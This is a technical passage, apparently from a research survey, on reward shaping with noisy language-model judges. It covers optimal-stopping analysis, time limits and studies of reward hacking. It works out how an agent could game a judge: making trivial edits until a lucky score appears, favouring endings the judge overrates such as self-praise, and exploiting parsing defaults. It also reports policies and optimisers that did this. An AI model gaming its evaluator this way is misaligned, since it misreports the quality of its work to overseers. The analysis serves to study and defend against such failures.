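The limit on the number of steps matters because, without a limit, discounting or penalties, an agent could keep going until its accumulated luck reached +1. For a random walk with steps of equal size up or down, this happens eventually with probability 1, but the expected waiting time is infinite. The theorem also holds without a fixed limit if the expected number of steps is finite and the average size of each change stays bounded. An evaluator with a bounded scale meets the second condition.

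With shared draws, the accumulated error after t steps is γ^t ε_t − ε_0. It is not a martingale, because the next step is expected to cancel the γ^t ε_t term.

Fresh draws no longer protect against the agent exploiting noise if it sees the leaving score before it decides whether to submit. This can happen when the program scores the current version at the start of each turn and puts the number in the prompt. The agent can then continue when the leaving score is low and submit when it is high. It gains because the high score is never subtracted, whereas an agent with shared draws gains by keeping a high score that was already added.

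Even a shared draw is safe if the agent has to commit to stopping before the evaluator scores the last state. For example, one action might both revise the report and submit it, with the evaluator scoring the result afterwards. The errors in earlier versions' scores have all cancelled, so the final error averages zero whatever the agent knew about those versions.

### How an agent can know the draw

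Many agent systems put the score in the agent's context. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), an external evaluator adds each trial's score to a record that the next agent reads before proposing a change. That evaluator measures training runs and is not a language model, but a designer could show an agent a language-model judge's scores in the same way.

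A judge's comments can also reveal the score. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, studied a model that turns pictures of tables into HTML and revises its output several times. After each version, a judge gives a score out of 100 and a list of errors, and the list goes into the next prompt. When the judge finds no errors, the prompt contains only a general instruction to improve the table. A model trained in such a loop could learn that this instruction signals a high score.

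An agent with access to tools may also be able to query the evaluator. If the training program uses the stored answer, the agent has already seen the score, including the random error, that will enter its return. If the program calls the evaluator again later, the agent has learned something about the average score but nothing about the random error that will enter its return.

A deterministic evaluator always gives the same text the same score, so each query shows the agent what that text will score later. Strictly speaking, the error on that text is then predictable, but even moving a comma makes a new text, whose score the agent can't know without another query. For an agent that tries one small edit after another, these errors work like random draws. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) notes that repeated queries to a deterministic checker on the same plan yield no new random observations,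 so the agent has to change the plan to get another draw.

Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and at zero the model should always choose its most likely next word. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that its chosen temperature of 0.7 caused between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated scores, depending on the judge. Only one judge became deterministic at zero. Kim also ran the judge at zero and still could not reproduce its rankings. Yagubyan (2026) points out in *The Coin Flip Judge?* that rounding and the way a provider groups requests can change the output. Most evaluators at zero temperature therefore have both an error fixed by the exact text and a smaller one that changes between calls.

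An agent that cannot learn its score in any of these ways cannot choose to stop on a lucky one. Its submissions will earn more after lucky draws and less after unlucky ones, which makes training noisier, but submitting gains nothing on average.

Submitting must also leave the scored text unchanged. If the submission step adds a cover page or reformats the document, and the evaluator scores the result as a new state, the agent loses the lucky score and gets a new one it has not seen.

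### The report as a search problem

Suppose now that the agent has finished its real work on the report. The true potential is 0.60 and further edits won't change it. Each trivial edit costs 0.01 and triggers a new shared draw, with an error anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3 with equal probability. There is no discounting and no deadline. If the current score is correct, an agent that makes N edits and then submits adds

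ε_N − 0.01N

to its return, since all the errors in between cancel.

Deciding when to stop on a high score is a classic problem in probability, often described as selling a house. An offer arrives each day, waiting another day costs a fixed amount, and the seller must decide when to accept. *Optimally Stopped Optimization* (2016) gives the solution, which is to accept the first offer at least as large as the expected return from searching. This threshold never changes, because offers come from the same distribution each day and a seller who turns one down faces the same problem again.

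For the report, let z be the error at which the agent is indifferent between submitting and making one more edit. If it edits, it gains only when the new error is above z. The average of that gain must equal the cost of the edit:

(0.3 − z)² / 1.2 = 0.01, so z ≈ 0.19.

The agent should therefore edit until the evaluator overrates the report by at least 0.19, which means a score of at least 0.79. Each draw has a probability of 0.11/0.6, or about 18%, of reaching that score. The number of draws is geometric with mean 5.5, so searching reduces the gain by about 0.055. The accepted error lies between 0.19 and 0.3 and averages 0.245. The net gain is 0.19, which equals the threshold because the agent is indifferent there between stopping and drawing again.

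*The Duration of Optimal Stopping Problems* (2018) gives a general formula for offers spread evenly between 0 and 1: the chance of accepting each one is √(2c), where c is the cost. Dividing the report's cost by the width of its error range gives c = 0.01/0.6 and again 5.5 draws. The search gets longer as edits become cheaper:

| Cost per edit | Submit when the error is at least | Average number of draws | Average error at submission |
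|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.27 | 17.3 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 5.5 | 0.245 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 2.4 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | −0.05 | 1.7 | 0.13 |

With fresh draws, the threshold is the same if the agent can see the score that will be subtracted when it leaves the state. It submits once that score is at least 0.19 above the true potential. The luck it gains by avoiding the last subtraction also averages 0.245.

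An error range of ±0.3 is wide. The highest and lowest of three draws from it would differ by 0.3 on average. In *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), four open-weight models reviewed the same scientific papers three times. All three overall scores agreed for 59.5% of papers, but for 22.1% the highest and lowest were at least a quarter of the scale apart. A single noise figure hides this variation. Yagubyan asked two judges the same comparison questions 50 times each. On average, about 14% of answers differed from the judge's majority verdict, but the medians were only 4% and 6%, and on one question the figure reached 56%.

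An agent does best by searching where the judge's scores are most erratic. *BEACON* (2025), which applies the same theory to sampling answers from language models, notes that a larger chance of exceptionally high offers raises the threshold for stopping. How erratic a judge is can also depend on the criterion, since Haldar and Hockenmaier found two judges highly consistent when they rated the coherence of summaries but very inconsistent when they rated fluency. If that holds for reports, an agent can gain more from lucky scores when the score includes fluency than when it checks only the facts.

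The gain is much smaller with the lower noise in the original report example, a normal error with σ = 0.05. With a penalty of 0.01 per edit, the threshold and the net gain are both about 0.025, and the search takes a little over three draws on average. When the current score is correct, another edit is not worth making if the penalty is more than 0.02. For the wide range of errors, that limit is 0.075.

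Some agents can make a fixed number of versions and submit the best one. If the errors are normal, the highest of four draws averages 1.03σ above the mean and the highest of ten averages 1.54σ, which is 0.051 and 0.077 when σ is 0.05. With a penalty of 0.01 for each version after the first, four versions give a net gain of about 0.02 and ten give a net loss of about 0.01. An agent that goes back to its best version keeps the lucky error only if the program has stored the draw for that text. In the house-selling problem, being able to return to an earlier offer doesn't help, because the seller has already accepted any offer that was good enough. It becomes useful when the number of attempts is limited.

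An agent can also collect several lucky scores at once. Bruss and Ferguson's *Multiple Buying or Selling with Vector Offers* describes a seller who has several houses, receives offers for all of them together and pays a single cost per round until the last one is sold. An agent would be in the same position if the evaluator scored each chapter of a report separately and the agent could leave chapters with lucky scores unchanged while editing the others.

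### What happens in loops that select on scores

Kim's experiment with tables shows that a high judge score can be a poor guide to accuracy after several revisions. For each table, Kim measured how closely the first version and seven revisions matched the correct table, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one dataset, choosing the version with the highest judge score, with ties broken at random, lowered accuracy by 0.014 compared with always keeping the first version. Choosing a version at random lowered it by the same amount, while choosing the most accurate of the eight would have raised it by 0.019. On a second dataset, choosing by judge score raised accuracy by 0.006 out of a possible 0.026. The experiment does not separate random from predictable error, but in either case most of what raised the winning score was not accuracy.

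The judge that ran the loop also gave equal scores to between 37.5% and 49.1% of pairs of different outputs. A coarse scale limits banking because rounding removes small errors, but when an error pushes the score up over a boundary, the agent gains a whole step on the scale.

Hatzel and colleagues tried to raise the scores of 984 papers through ten rounds of review and cosmetic revision. When they reviewed the unedited papers again for comparison, 27% ended with a higher score, 28% with a lower one and the rest with the same. Random error should produce a nearly even split like this when nobody chooses when to stop. Of the edited papers, 36% ended with a higher score and 22% with a lower one. Every paper went through all ten rounds, so the difference must come from the edits, through clearer writing or wording that the reviewer tends to prefer. An author who could stop after any round would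 also keep the random gains.

The two experiments show that judges make the kind of errors a policy could exploit by ending an episode on a score that is high by luck, and that picking the highest score can select for error. Neither experiment trained an agent on shaping rewards, so they do not show that a policy learns to do this.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) calculates the effect for agents that retry until a checker accepts. If b is the probability that an attempt is both wrong and accepted, and s is the probability that any attempt is accepted, the agent needs 1/s attempts on average and ends with wrong work with probability b/s. Suppose 80% of attempts are wrong, and the checker accepts 10% of those and 90% of the correct ones. Then b is 0.08 and s is 0.26, so the agent ends with wrong work 31% of the time.

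This calculation assumes independent attempts. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) allows each new proposal to depend in any way on earlier scores and comments. A high score is weaker evidence when the loop has had many chances to produce one, so the method divides the allowed risk of accepting wrong work among the rounds. Its measure of evidence averages at most 1 for wrong proposals. For a 10% risk, a single proposal would need a value of at least 10. If ten rounds share that risk equally, each gets 1%, and the first accepted proposal needs at least 100.

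### When banking beats finishing the task

An agent may still have real work to do when it receives a lucky score. Let g be the net amount the work would add to its return, which is the increase in task reward plus the increase in the true final potential, minus any reward lost by doing the work. Whether the agent does the work depends on what it can do afterwards.

Suppose first that finishing closes the episode and the evaluator scores the result only once. The error on that score averages zero, so finishing is worth g. A search by trivial edits is worth 0.19, so the agent searches if g is below 0.19. For example, a revision that raises the report's quality by 0.08 and carries a penalty of 0.02 adds 0.08 to both the task reward and the final potential, so g is 0.14. The agent instead makes five or six trivial edits and submits the weaker report. Counting only quality and penalties, it gives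 up a gain of 0.06 and loses about 0.055 on the edits.

Hard tasks make this worse. If the agent has a 10% chance of earning a success reward of 1, the expected reward from trying is only 0.10, ignoring any change in the potential.

If the agent can keep editing after the real revision, the conflict is much weaker. The revision also triggers a new draw of the error, and the agent can then make more edits to look for a higher one. It skips the revision only if the current error is above g + 0.20. Since no error exceeds 0.3, the agent always carries out a revision worth 0.10 or more. With g = 0.05, about one draw in twelve is high enough that the agent submits without revising. In most cases the agent makes the revision and then wastes steps on trivial edits.

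Some training schemes try to ensure that finishing a task always earns more reward. *Tev* (2026) rewards agents for changes in a progress score that equals 1 exactly when the task's final check passes. It deliberately gives up the invariance of the 1999 theorem so that partial progress counts, but it still requires every passing run to earn more than every failing run. Random error in the score could break that rule. With errors of up to 0.3, a failed run with a true progress of 0.8 could score 1.1. If scores are capped at 1, the failed run could still tie with a successful one. The cap does limit upward errors near the top of the scale, so most of the remaining errors there are downward.

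### Discounting, and putting off a bad ending

Discounting makes the search less attractive because each edit delays everything the agent receives on submission. For a report with a task reward and a true potential of 0.60 each, one step of delay at γ = 0.99 lowers the return by 0.01 × 1.20 = 0.012, which is more than the edit itself does. The threshold falls from 0.19 to about 0.13, and the average number of draws falls from 5.5 to 3.6. A report worth half as much loses half as much from a delay, so discounting discourages the search least when the work is poor. The length of the episode so far makes no difference, as with the final potential itself.

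The same incentive makes an agent delay ending the episode when the evaluator's score is too low. If the evaluator has underrated the report by 0.2, submitting makes that loss permanent, while one more edit cancels it and brings a new score. With a penalty of 0.01 per edit, the agent prefers to edit after any error below 0.19, which is 82% of draws. These include every score that is correct or too low, so the agent will often keep changing a finished report.

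When the penalty for each edit is large, only this second effect remains. At a penalty of 0.1, the agent accepts a correct score but edits again when the error is below −0.05. The errors at submission then average 0.13, although the agent rejects only bad draws. An evaluator that is right on average will therefore overrate the work this agent submits. The agent accepts every draw only when the penalty is 0.3 or more.

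This behaviour may look like a more familiar fault. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus repeated at every step can delay the end of an episode by making longer episodes more rewarding. An agent that collects such a bonus has a reason to continue whatever its latest score, whereas an agent avoiding a bad draw loses reward with every extra step and submits as soon as the score is high enough.

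## Learning what earns a high score at the end

An agent that never sees its scores gains nothing on average from random error, but it can still gain from predictable error. If the evaluator scores every report that opens with a neat summary 0.03 too high, an agent that always writes one gets the extra 0.03 whenever it submits. The agent can learn to do this without knowing about the error, because training makes the actions from high-return episodes more likely, and neat summaries appear in those episodes more often than the quality of the reports would justify.

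### How the average error rises

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact formula for how one training update changes the average of any property of a model's outputs. Let x be the amount of the property in an output, and let ω be the factor by which the update multiplies that output's probability. Under the old policy ω averages 1, so

change in E[x] = E[ωx] − E[x] = Cov(ω, x).

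Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how a trait changes between generations under natural selection. The full equation has a second term for properties whose measurement changes along with the model. That term is zero here as long as the evaluator stays the same, because the evaluator's predictable error on a given text doesn't depend on which policy wrote it.

For the end of an episode, the property of interest is b(s_T), the predictable error of the final state. Suppose that an update changes each episode's probability in proportion to its return, so that ω = 1 + η(R − R̄), where η is a small step size and R̄ is the average return. Take γ = 1 and a fixed starting state. Apart from a constant and random error, the return is then G + Φ(s_T) + b(s_T), where G is the total task reward, and the formula gives

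change in average b(s_T) = η [Var(b) + Cov(G + Φ(s_T), b)].

Random error drops out because it is uncorrelated with b. The variance is positive whenever the evaluator overrates some of the agent's endings more than others. The average error therefore rises with every update unless the overrated reports are enough worse in other respects to outweigh the variance. Real updates don't follow this exactly, because changing a network's weights for one text also changes the probability of similar texts.

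Suppose 10% of the agent's reports open with a neat summary that makes no difference to quality. If each update multiplies an episode's probability by e^R (and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1), the odds of a summary rise by about 3% per update. After 147 updates, 90% of reports have one.

A summary that makes the report slightly worse can also spread. Quality counts in both the task reward and the final potential, so lowering it by 0.01 lowers the agent's return by 0.02. The evaluator's error adds 0.03, which leaves a net gain of 0.01, so the summary spreads a third as fast as one that leaves quality unchanged. A summary that lowers quality by 0.015 or more doesn't spread.

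Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt contained a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions changed almost exactly as the formula predicted. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the trained models followed nearly every wrong one in the test. Unlike following suggestions, an evaluator's error is part of the reward, so endings that the evaluator overrates can become more common even if they have no connection with good work.

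But the ending must already occur occasionally for training to make it more common. In a simulation by the same researchers, a property that none of the outputs had could not become more common, even if it would have correlated strongly with the reward.

### What training does with each kind of error

Researchers who study automatic checkers have compared random and predictable errors directly, by adding them to checkers that were otherwise exact. Suppose a checker accepts a correct answer with probability TPR and a wrong one with probability FPR, regardless of what else the answer contains. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this case for GRPO, a training algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. In their model, the direction of learning depends only on

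J = TPR − FPR.

A checker that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. With this checker, the share of wrong answers still shrinks towards zero during training, but more slowly than with a perfect one. At J = 0 training favours neither correct nor wrong answers, and below zero the wrong answers take over. Zero-mean error in a final score acts like noise with a positive J, because it doesn't change the average difference between the scores of two endings.

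*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and finds that training often tolerates a lot of random error. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. But a different model collapsed when rewards were reversed for only 30% of questions, even though J = 0.4 predicts slow learning at worst.

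Predictable errors can be far more damaging. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on long sums with a checker that gave full reward to any response containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that the resulting accuracy was 85.6% with an exact checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the models mostly still worked through the sum, but with "python" they wrote imitation code followed by an arbitrary number as its output.

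Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to a pattern's conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the pattern would have under an exact checker. When a pattern is common at the start and goes with poor answers, rewarding it makes the model unlearn the task. When a common pattern goes with good answers, progress usually stops at a middling level. A rare pattern that goes with poor answers tends to disappear before the model can exploit it.

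The checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor guide to the outcome. In another set of runs, the checker accepted wrong answers within a margin on either side of the correct one. Accepting them only above or only below the correct answer made the checker more accurate at the start, but the trained models did worse. The initial error rate covers only the endings the agent writes at the start, and training changes which endings it writes.

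Agents also learn to avoid being underrated. When the checker rejected every response in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. The other filled its responses with repetitive English words, which made the language detector misidentify the language.

The words in these experiments raised the reward from 0 to 1, as much as solving the problem would. An error of 0.03 in a progress score creates a much weaker incentive, and a task reward counteracts it if the overrated ending is worse. The experiments do show that a policy can find such an error without seeing its rewards as text.

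### Stored scores and small batches

Random error averages out when the program scores a state anew on each visit. If it instead scores the state once and reuses that score for the rest of training, the error becomes a fixed property of the state, like b(s), and the agent can learn which endings have favourable errors.

For example, say an agent can finish a short task with any of ten equally good answers, each scored with a random error of σ = 0.05. If the evaluator scores every submission afresh, all ten earn the same on average. If the program keeps the first score for each answer, the luckiest one is overrated by 0.077 on average for the rest of training, and the policy learns to favour it. A correctly scored answer whose quality was 0.03 higher would still earn less, because its extra quality, counted twice, adds only 0.06.

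Caching restores the cancellation within an episode, as any shared draw does, but it also makes the last error easier to learn. How much easier depends on how long the program keeps the scores. If it clears them when the episode ends, the next episode uses a new draw.

Storing scores by exact text matters most when the same endings recur, as with short answers or positions on a small grid. An agent rarely writes the same long report twice, but a scoring model trained on stored judgements can have a similar effect by extending their errors to similar states. Müller and Kudenko reuse each stored label whenever they retrain their network. With a potential of zero at terminal states, however, the stored errors affect only earlier states.

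Training a scoring model also averages out some of the random error, and the error that remains is predictable. In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, a scoring model learned from thousands of pairs of states, each ranked once by a language model. On a grid with one locked door, the language model Mixtral ranked 65% of pairs correctly, while the scoring model trained on its rankings ranked 74% correctly.

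Small batches cause a different problem, even when every submission gets a new draw. Suppose one ending is worth 0.05 more than another, and the learner has one return for each, with an error of σ = 0.05 in each return. The worse ending will have the higher return 24% of the time. With four returns for each ending, the worse one will have the higher average 8% of the time, and with sixteen, 0.2%.

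These mistakes favour neither ending in the long run, but each one changes what the agent tries next. If a few lucky scores make the worse ending common, the agent seldom tries the better one, and the learner gets few of the scores that would correct the mistake. The agent has then learned from too little evidence, but it doesn't keep earning extra reward, because the errors in new scores for the worse ending average zero.

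GRPO can enlarge the error at this stage. It takes a group of responses to one prompt and turns their rewards r_i into advantages,

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

When all the responses are equally good, their scores differ only because of evaluator error, and dividing by their standard deviation makes those differences as large as real differences in quality would be. The luckiest of eight responses gets an advantage of about 1.4 whether σ is 0.05 or 0.005.

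Noise that differs between the responses in a group seems to do more harm than noise they share. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Reversing rewards for whole groups, at rates of up to 15%, left the best validation reward within 2 points of the noise-free run. The random error in a final score differs from response to response, so it is the more harmful kind.

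A coarser score would hide small errors by producing more ties, but the learner has nothing to compare when responses tie. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this trade-off with groups of eight responses to medical and scientific questions. For each criterion, the judge gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings and a better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. They were also less noisy in seven of the eight settings, where repeated ratings agreed more often than repeated verdicts.

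The same study found that more accurate judging does not necessarily produce a better policy. With the stronger of the two judges, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings but led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Another language model graded those policies, so some of the improvement may come from errors that the grader and the training judge share.

### Errors earlier in the episode

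Predictable and stored errors at intermediate states cancel and leave the best policy unchanged, but they can still mislead the agent for a while. By Wiewiora's result, they act like bad initial value estimates in a simple learner.

An agent with a learning rate of 0.1 removes a tenth of the remaining error in a draft's estimate at each visit, provided its estimates of what follows are right. If it starts out overrating a draft by 0.3, it needs 22 visits to bring the estimate within 0.03 of the true value. An underrated draft can mislead the agent for longer, because an agent that avoids the draft doesn't learn what it leads to. The low estimate then remains until the agent tries the draft for some other reason.

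At the last state, more experience doesn't correct the error. The overrating enters as reward there, and each further visit confirms it.

The effect of a bad first guess depends on the rest of the set-up. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* shows that the learner's starting Q-values and the task's own rewards affect how well a potential guides exploration. Adding the same constant to every state's potential can improve the guidance without changing which states have higher potential.

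In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, agents trained on rankings from the two weaker language models never learned the grids with locked doors. Their failure looks like misdirected exploration, but the objective may also have been wrong, because score differences replaced the task reward in those runs. Müller and Kudenko's agents kept the task reward and learned their task even when every label was wrong. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

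### Policies trained or selected on a judge's score

When γ = 1 and the last potential stays in the return, shaping adds the evaluator's final score to the task reward. Many systems already train language models directly on a judge's score, so their failures are relevant here. The main difference is that a shaped agent also receives a task reward, which can discourage it from pursuing a high score without doing the task. This may not help early in training on a hard task, because while every attempt fails, the task reward is always zero and only the final score distinguishes one episode from another.

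Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long a policy takes to find a judge's bias. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using a larger model as judge. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward when it found one planted feature, such as self-praise. The researchers recorded the original score separately, so they could see when it diverged from the reward with the bonus. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses that had the feature had both passed set thresholds.

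The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs:

| Feature the judge overrated | Training data | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Start of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm or reassuring phrases | Health questions | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| A fixed structure | Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
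| Self-praise | Health questions | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses early in training. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in the successful ones. Within each dataset, a higher ratio went with an earlier start. This fits the formula for the average error, where the covariance between error and quality speeds up or slows down the growth. Each dataset had only three runs, but the pattern held when Wang and colleagues changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

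Self-praise here included closing statements that the response met all the requirements, which an agent could easily add to a report before submitting it. The policy took longest to learn self-praise, but self-praise lowered the model's score on a health benchmark the most. The model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. After training with the self-praise bonus, it scored 36.1. With the bonuses for particular words and for tone, it scored 44.4 and 43.2, still slightly higher than before training.

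Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy may rarely have produced the feature in the two runs without hacking. A bonus of 0.5 is also much larger than the errors in the report example. Smaller errors would probably take longer to spread, and a training run might end first.

Unmodified judges have produced similar failures. Gupta and Joshi describe one training run in which 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty outputs that became fixed within about 170 steps. An agent that can choose when to submit could submit such an output immediately.

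Optimisation can exploit a judge without changing a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote the prompt of an agent reviewing contracts and kept the versions that scored better. A judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser added a standard introduction full of the judge's preferred terms, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

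Wahi also found errors in the code around a judge. An optimiser replaced the judge's scoring instructions with a placeholder, so the judge's replies no longer contained ratings. The program then recorded a default rating of 3 for everything. This happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken prompt. If a shaping program filled in missing scores the same way, an agent with a poor draft could gain from an ending that the evaluator cannot parse. Wahi's figures come from single runs on small test sets, so they show that an optimiser can find such errors but don't establish how often it will.

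A judge can also fail without strongly favoring bad work. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and selected the highest-scoring response for each prompt. The scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all responses but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. Choosing by score achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

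Agreement across prompts does little to help an agent choose an ending, because the agent chooses only among endings to its own task. About two-thirds of the pairs had tied scores, so many of the selections were partly random, but on average they were still better than chance. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that the judge preferred overrated responses. In a pilot where all the responses came from one model, as in a GRPO group, selection captured only 2.2% of the possible gain. The pilot had 24 prompts, too few for a reliable estimate.

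On a shared sample of 500 prompts, five judges captured between 18.6% and 69.4% of the possible gain. Landesberg tested one round of selection and trained no policy, so we can't infer from these figures how well even the best judge would perform after hundreds of updates. Gupta and Joshi cite one reason for concern, a checker whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger.

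## Time limits and truncated episodes

So far the agent has ended its own episodes, by submitting a report or reaching a goal, but many episodes end because time runs out. The last potential still stays in the return, but setting it to zero is not always the right correction, because the task may not be over.

### Two kinds of time limit

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes time limits that are part of the task from those used only for training. A two-hour exam has a limit of the first kind, because nothing written after the two hours counts. A robot that should walk indefinitely has no time limit in its task, but its designer may restart it every few hundred steps so that it practises from many different positions.

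When the time limit is part of the task, running out of time is a termination. No reward follows, so the last state has a value of zero. The time left also affects what the agent should do, so the state has to include it. Pardo and colleagues show why with a two-state task. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It can never leave the second state, where every step gives a reward of -1. The best plan is to jump on the last step, but an agent that can't tell how much time is left does best by never jumping.

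When a time limit exists only for training, reaching it is a truncation. The task could have continued, so the learner should bootstrap, using its value estimate for the last state in place of the rewards that would have followed.

The paper illustrates the distinction with a small grid that has a goal with a reward of 50 in one corner and a goal with a reward of 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of -1, standing still gives 0, and the episode stops after three steps. An agent that gets the remaining time as an input goes to the nearest goal if it can reach it in time and otherwise stands still. An agent that bootstraps at the cut-off heads for the 50 from everywhere, even from cells more than three steps away. The standard agent, which doesn't get the time as an input or bootstrap at the cut-off, solves neither version of the task. It always moves towards the nearest goal,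 even when it can't reach it in time.

The difference is just as large on harder tasks. On a simulated one-legged robot, an agent trained with bootstrapping in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. Another agent, whose input included its 300-step time limit, learned to throw itself forward and fall just before the end. This gains a little distance, but it is useful only if the task really ends there.

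Language-model agents face both kinds of limit. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), an episode ends when the agent signals completion or reaches its turn limit, and the same tests decide whether it succeeded in either case, so the limit is part of the task. *SAPO* (2026) also models each episode as a decision process with a finite horizon. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) instead limits the agent to 10 turns in training, to keep the trajectories short, and allows up to 60 in testing. The limits differ partly because the agent handles only the user's first request in training and all of them in testing. Still, an agent that needs an eleventh turn for the first request could take it in testing but not in training.

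Some tasks fall in between. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* treats its 324-step limit as a truncation, but the reward for reaching the goal falls steadily with the number of steps, from nearly 1 to 0.1 at the limit. Time therefore matters in this task, although the agent can't see how much time has passed.

### The learning target at the cut-off

Suppose the last step goes from s to s_T and earns a task reward r. With shaping and bootstrapping, the learner's target for the value of s is

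r + γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s) + γV'(s_T),

where V' is the shaped value. As the theorem of 1999 implies, V' = V − Φ in any state from which the task continues. A program can change this target in two ways at a cut-off. It can set the last potential to zero, which removes γΦ(s_T), and it can refuse to bootstrap, which removes γV'(s_T).

If the limit only serves training, both terms should stay. Substituting V − Φ for V' gives

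r + γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s) + γV(s_T) − γΦ(s_T) = r + γV(s_T) − Φ(s).

This is the target without shaping, lowered by Φ(s), as the theorem requires. If the time limit is part of the task, both terms should be dropped, as at any other termination, which leaves r − Φ(s).

A program that makes only one of the two changes introduces an error. If it keeps the potential but doesn't bootstrap, γΦ(s_T) stays in the return. If it sets the potential to zero but still bootstraps, the critic's estimate subtracts a potential that the agent never received.

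For example, suppose γ = 0.99 and r = 0. The agent has moved from a draft with potential 0.50 to one with potential 0.60, and it would earn 0.80 on average if it could continue from there.

| Last potential | Bootstrapping | Target | In the example | When it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Yes | r + γV(s_T) − Φ(s) | 0.292 | The limit only serves training |
| Zero | No | r − Φ(s) | −0.500 | The limit belongs to the task |
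| Kept | No | r + γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s) | 0.094 | Too high by γΦ(s_T) = 0.594 for a task limit |
| Zero | Yes | r + γV(s_T) − γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s) | −0.302 | Too low by γΦ(s_T) = 0.594 for a training limit |

Keeping the potential without bootstrapping leaves the familiar final potential term, here seen from the last step.

The opposite mistake penalises the agent for being in a promising state when time runs out. Suppose a learner that can't see the time treats one step in 50 as a cut-off. Each step that ends in a state with a potential of 0.60 then reduces its reward by an average of 0.594/50, or about 0.012. This is slightly more than the penalty for an edit in the earlier examples, and it is larger for better drafts. Because the learner bootstraps, its value estimate also includes the later penalties it expects. If the agent stayed at this level indefinitely, the penalties would lower its estimated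 value by 0.012/(1 − 0.99), or about 1.2, twice the error from a single cut-off.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* shows that if the critic is perfect, meaning it equals V − Φ, its prediction error on each step is the same as without shaping. PPO uses these errors to estimate how good each action was, so those estimates don't change either. The result requires a zero potential at true endings, bootstrapping at the time limit, and no reward rescaling. The paper's experiments do rescale the rewards, so the result holds only approximately there. The critic in those experiments also has to estimate V − Φ from a small view of the grid, while Φ depends on the agent's position on the whole map.

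### A cut-off that the agent learned to avoid

A program's two settings can also be consistent with each other but wrong for the kind of limit. If the program treats a training limit as the end of the task, the target is too low by γV(s_T), or 0.792 in the example. This error does not depend on the potential, so it would be the same without shaping, but it can still determine what the agent learns.

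Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) encountered it in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* while training agents from emergency stops. A supervisor, simulated in their experiments by a well-trained policy, watches the agent and ends the episode when the agent does something unacceptable. Their method starts from an existing policy and adds a reward of −1 for each stop. The rest of the objective keeps the agent close to that policy.

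One experiment isolated the effect of the ending by training an agent to land a simulated spacecraft with the added reward set to zero throughout. A stop then carried no penalty, so the agent should have kept its original policy. But the program treated each stop as a termination, and the agent learned to avoid the stops. Its rate of successful landings fell sharply.

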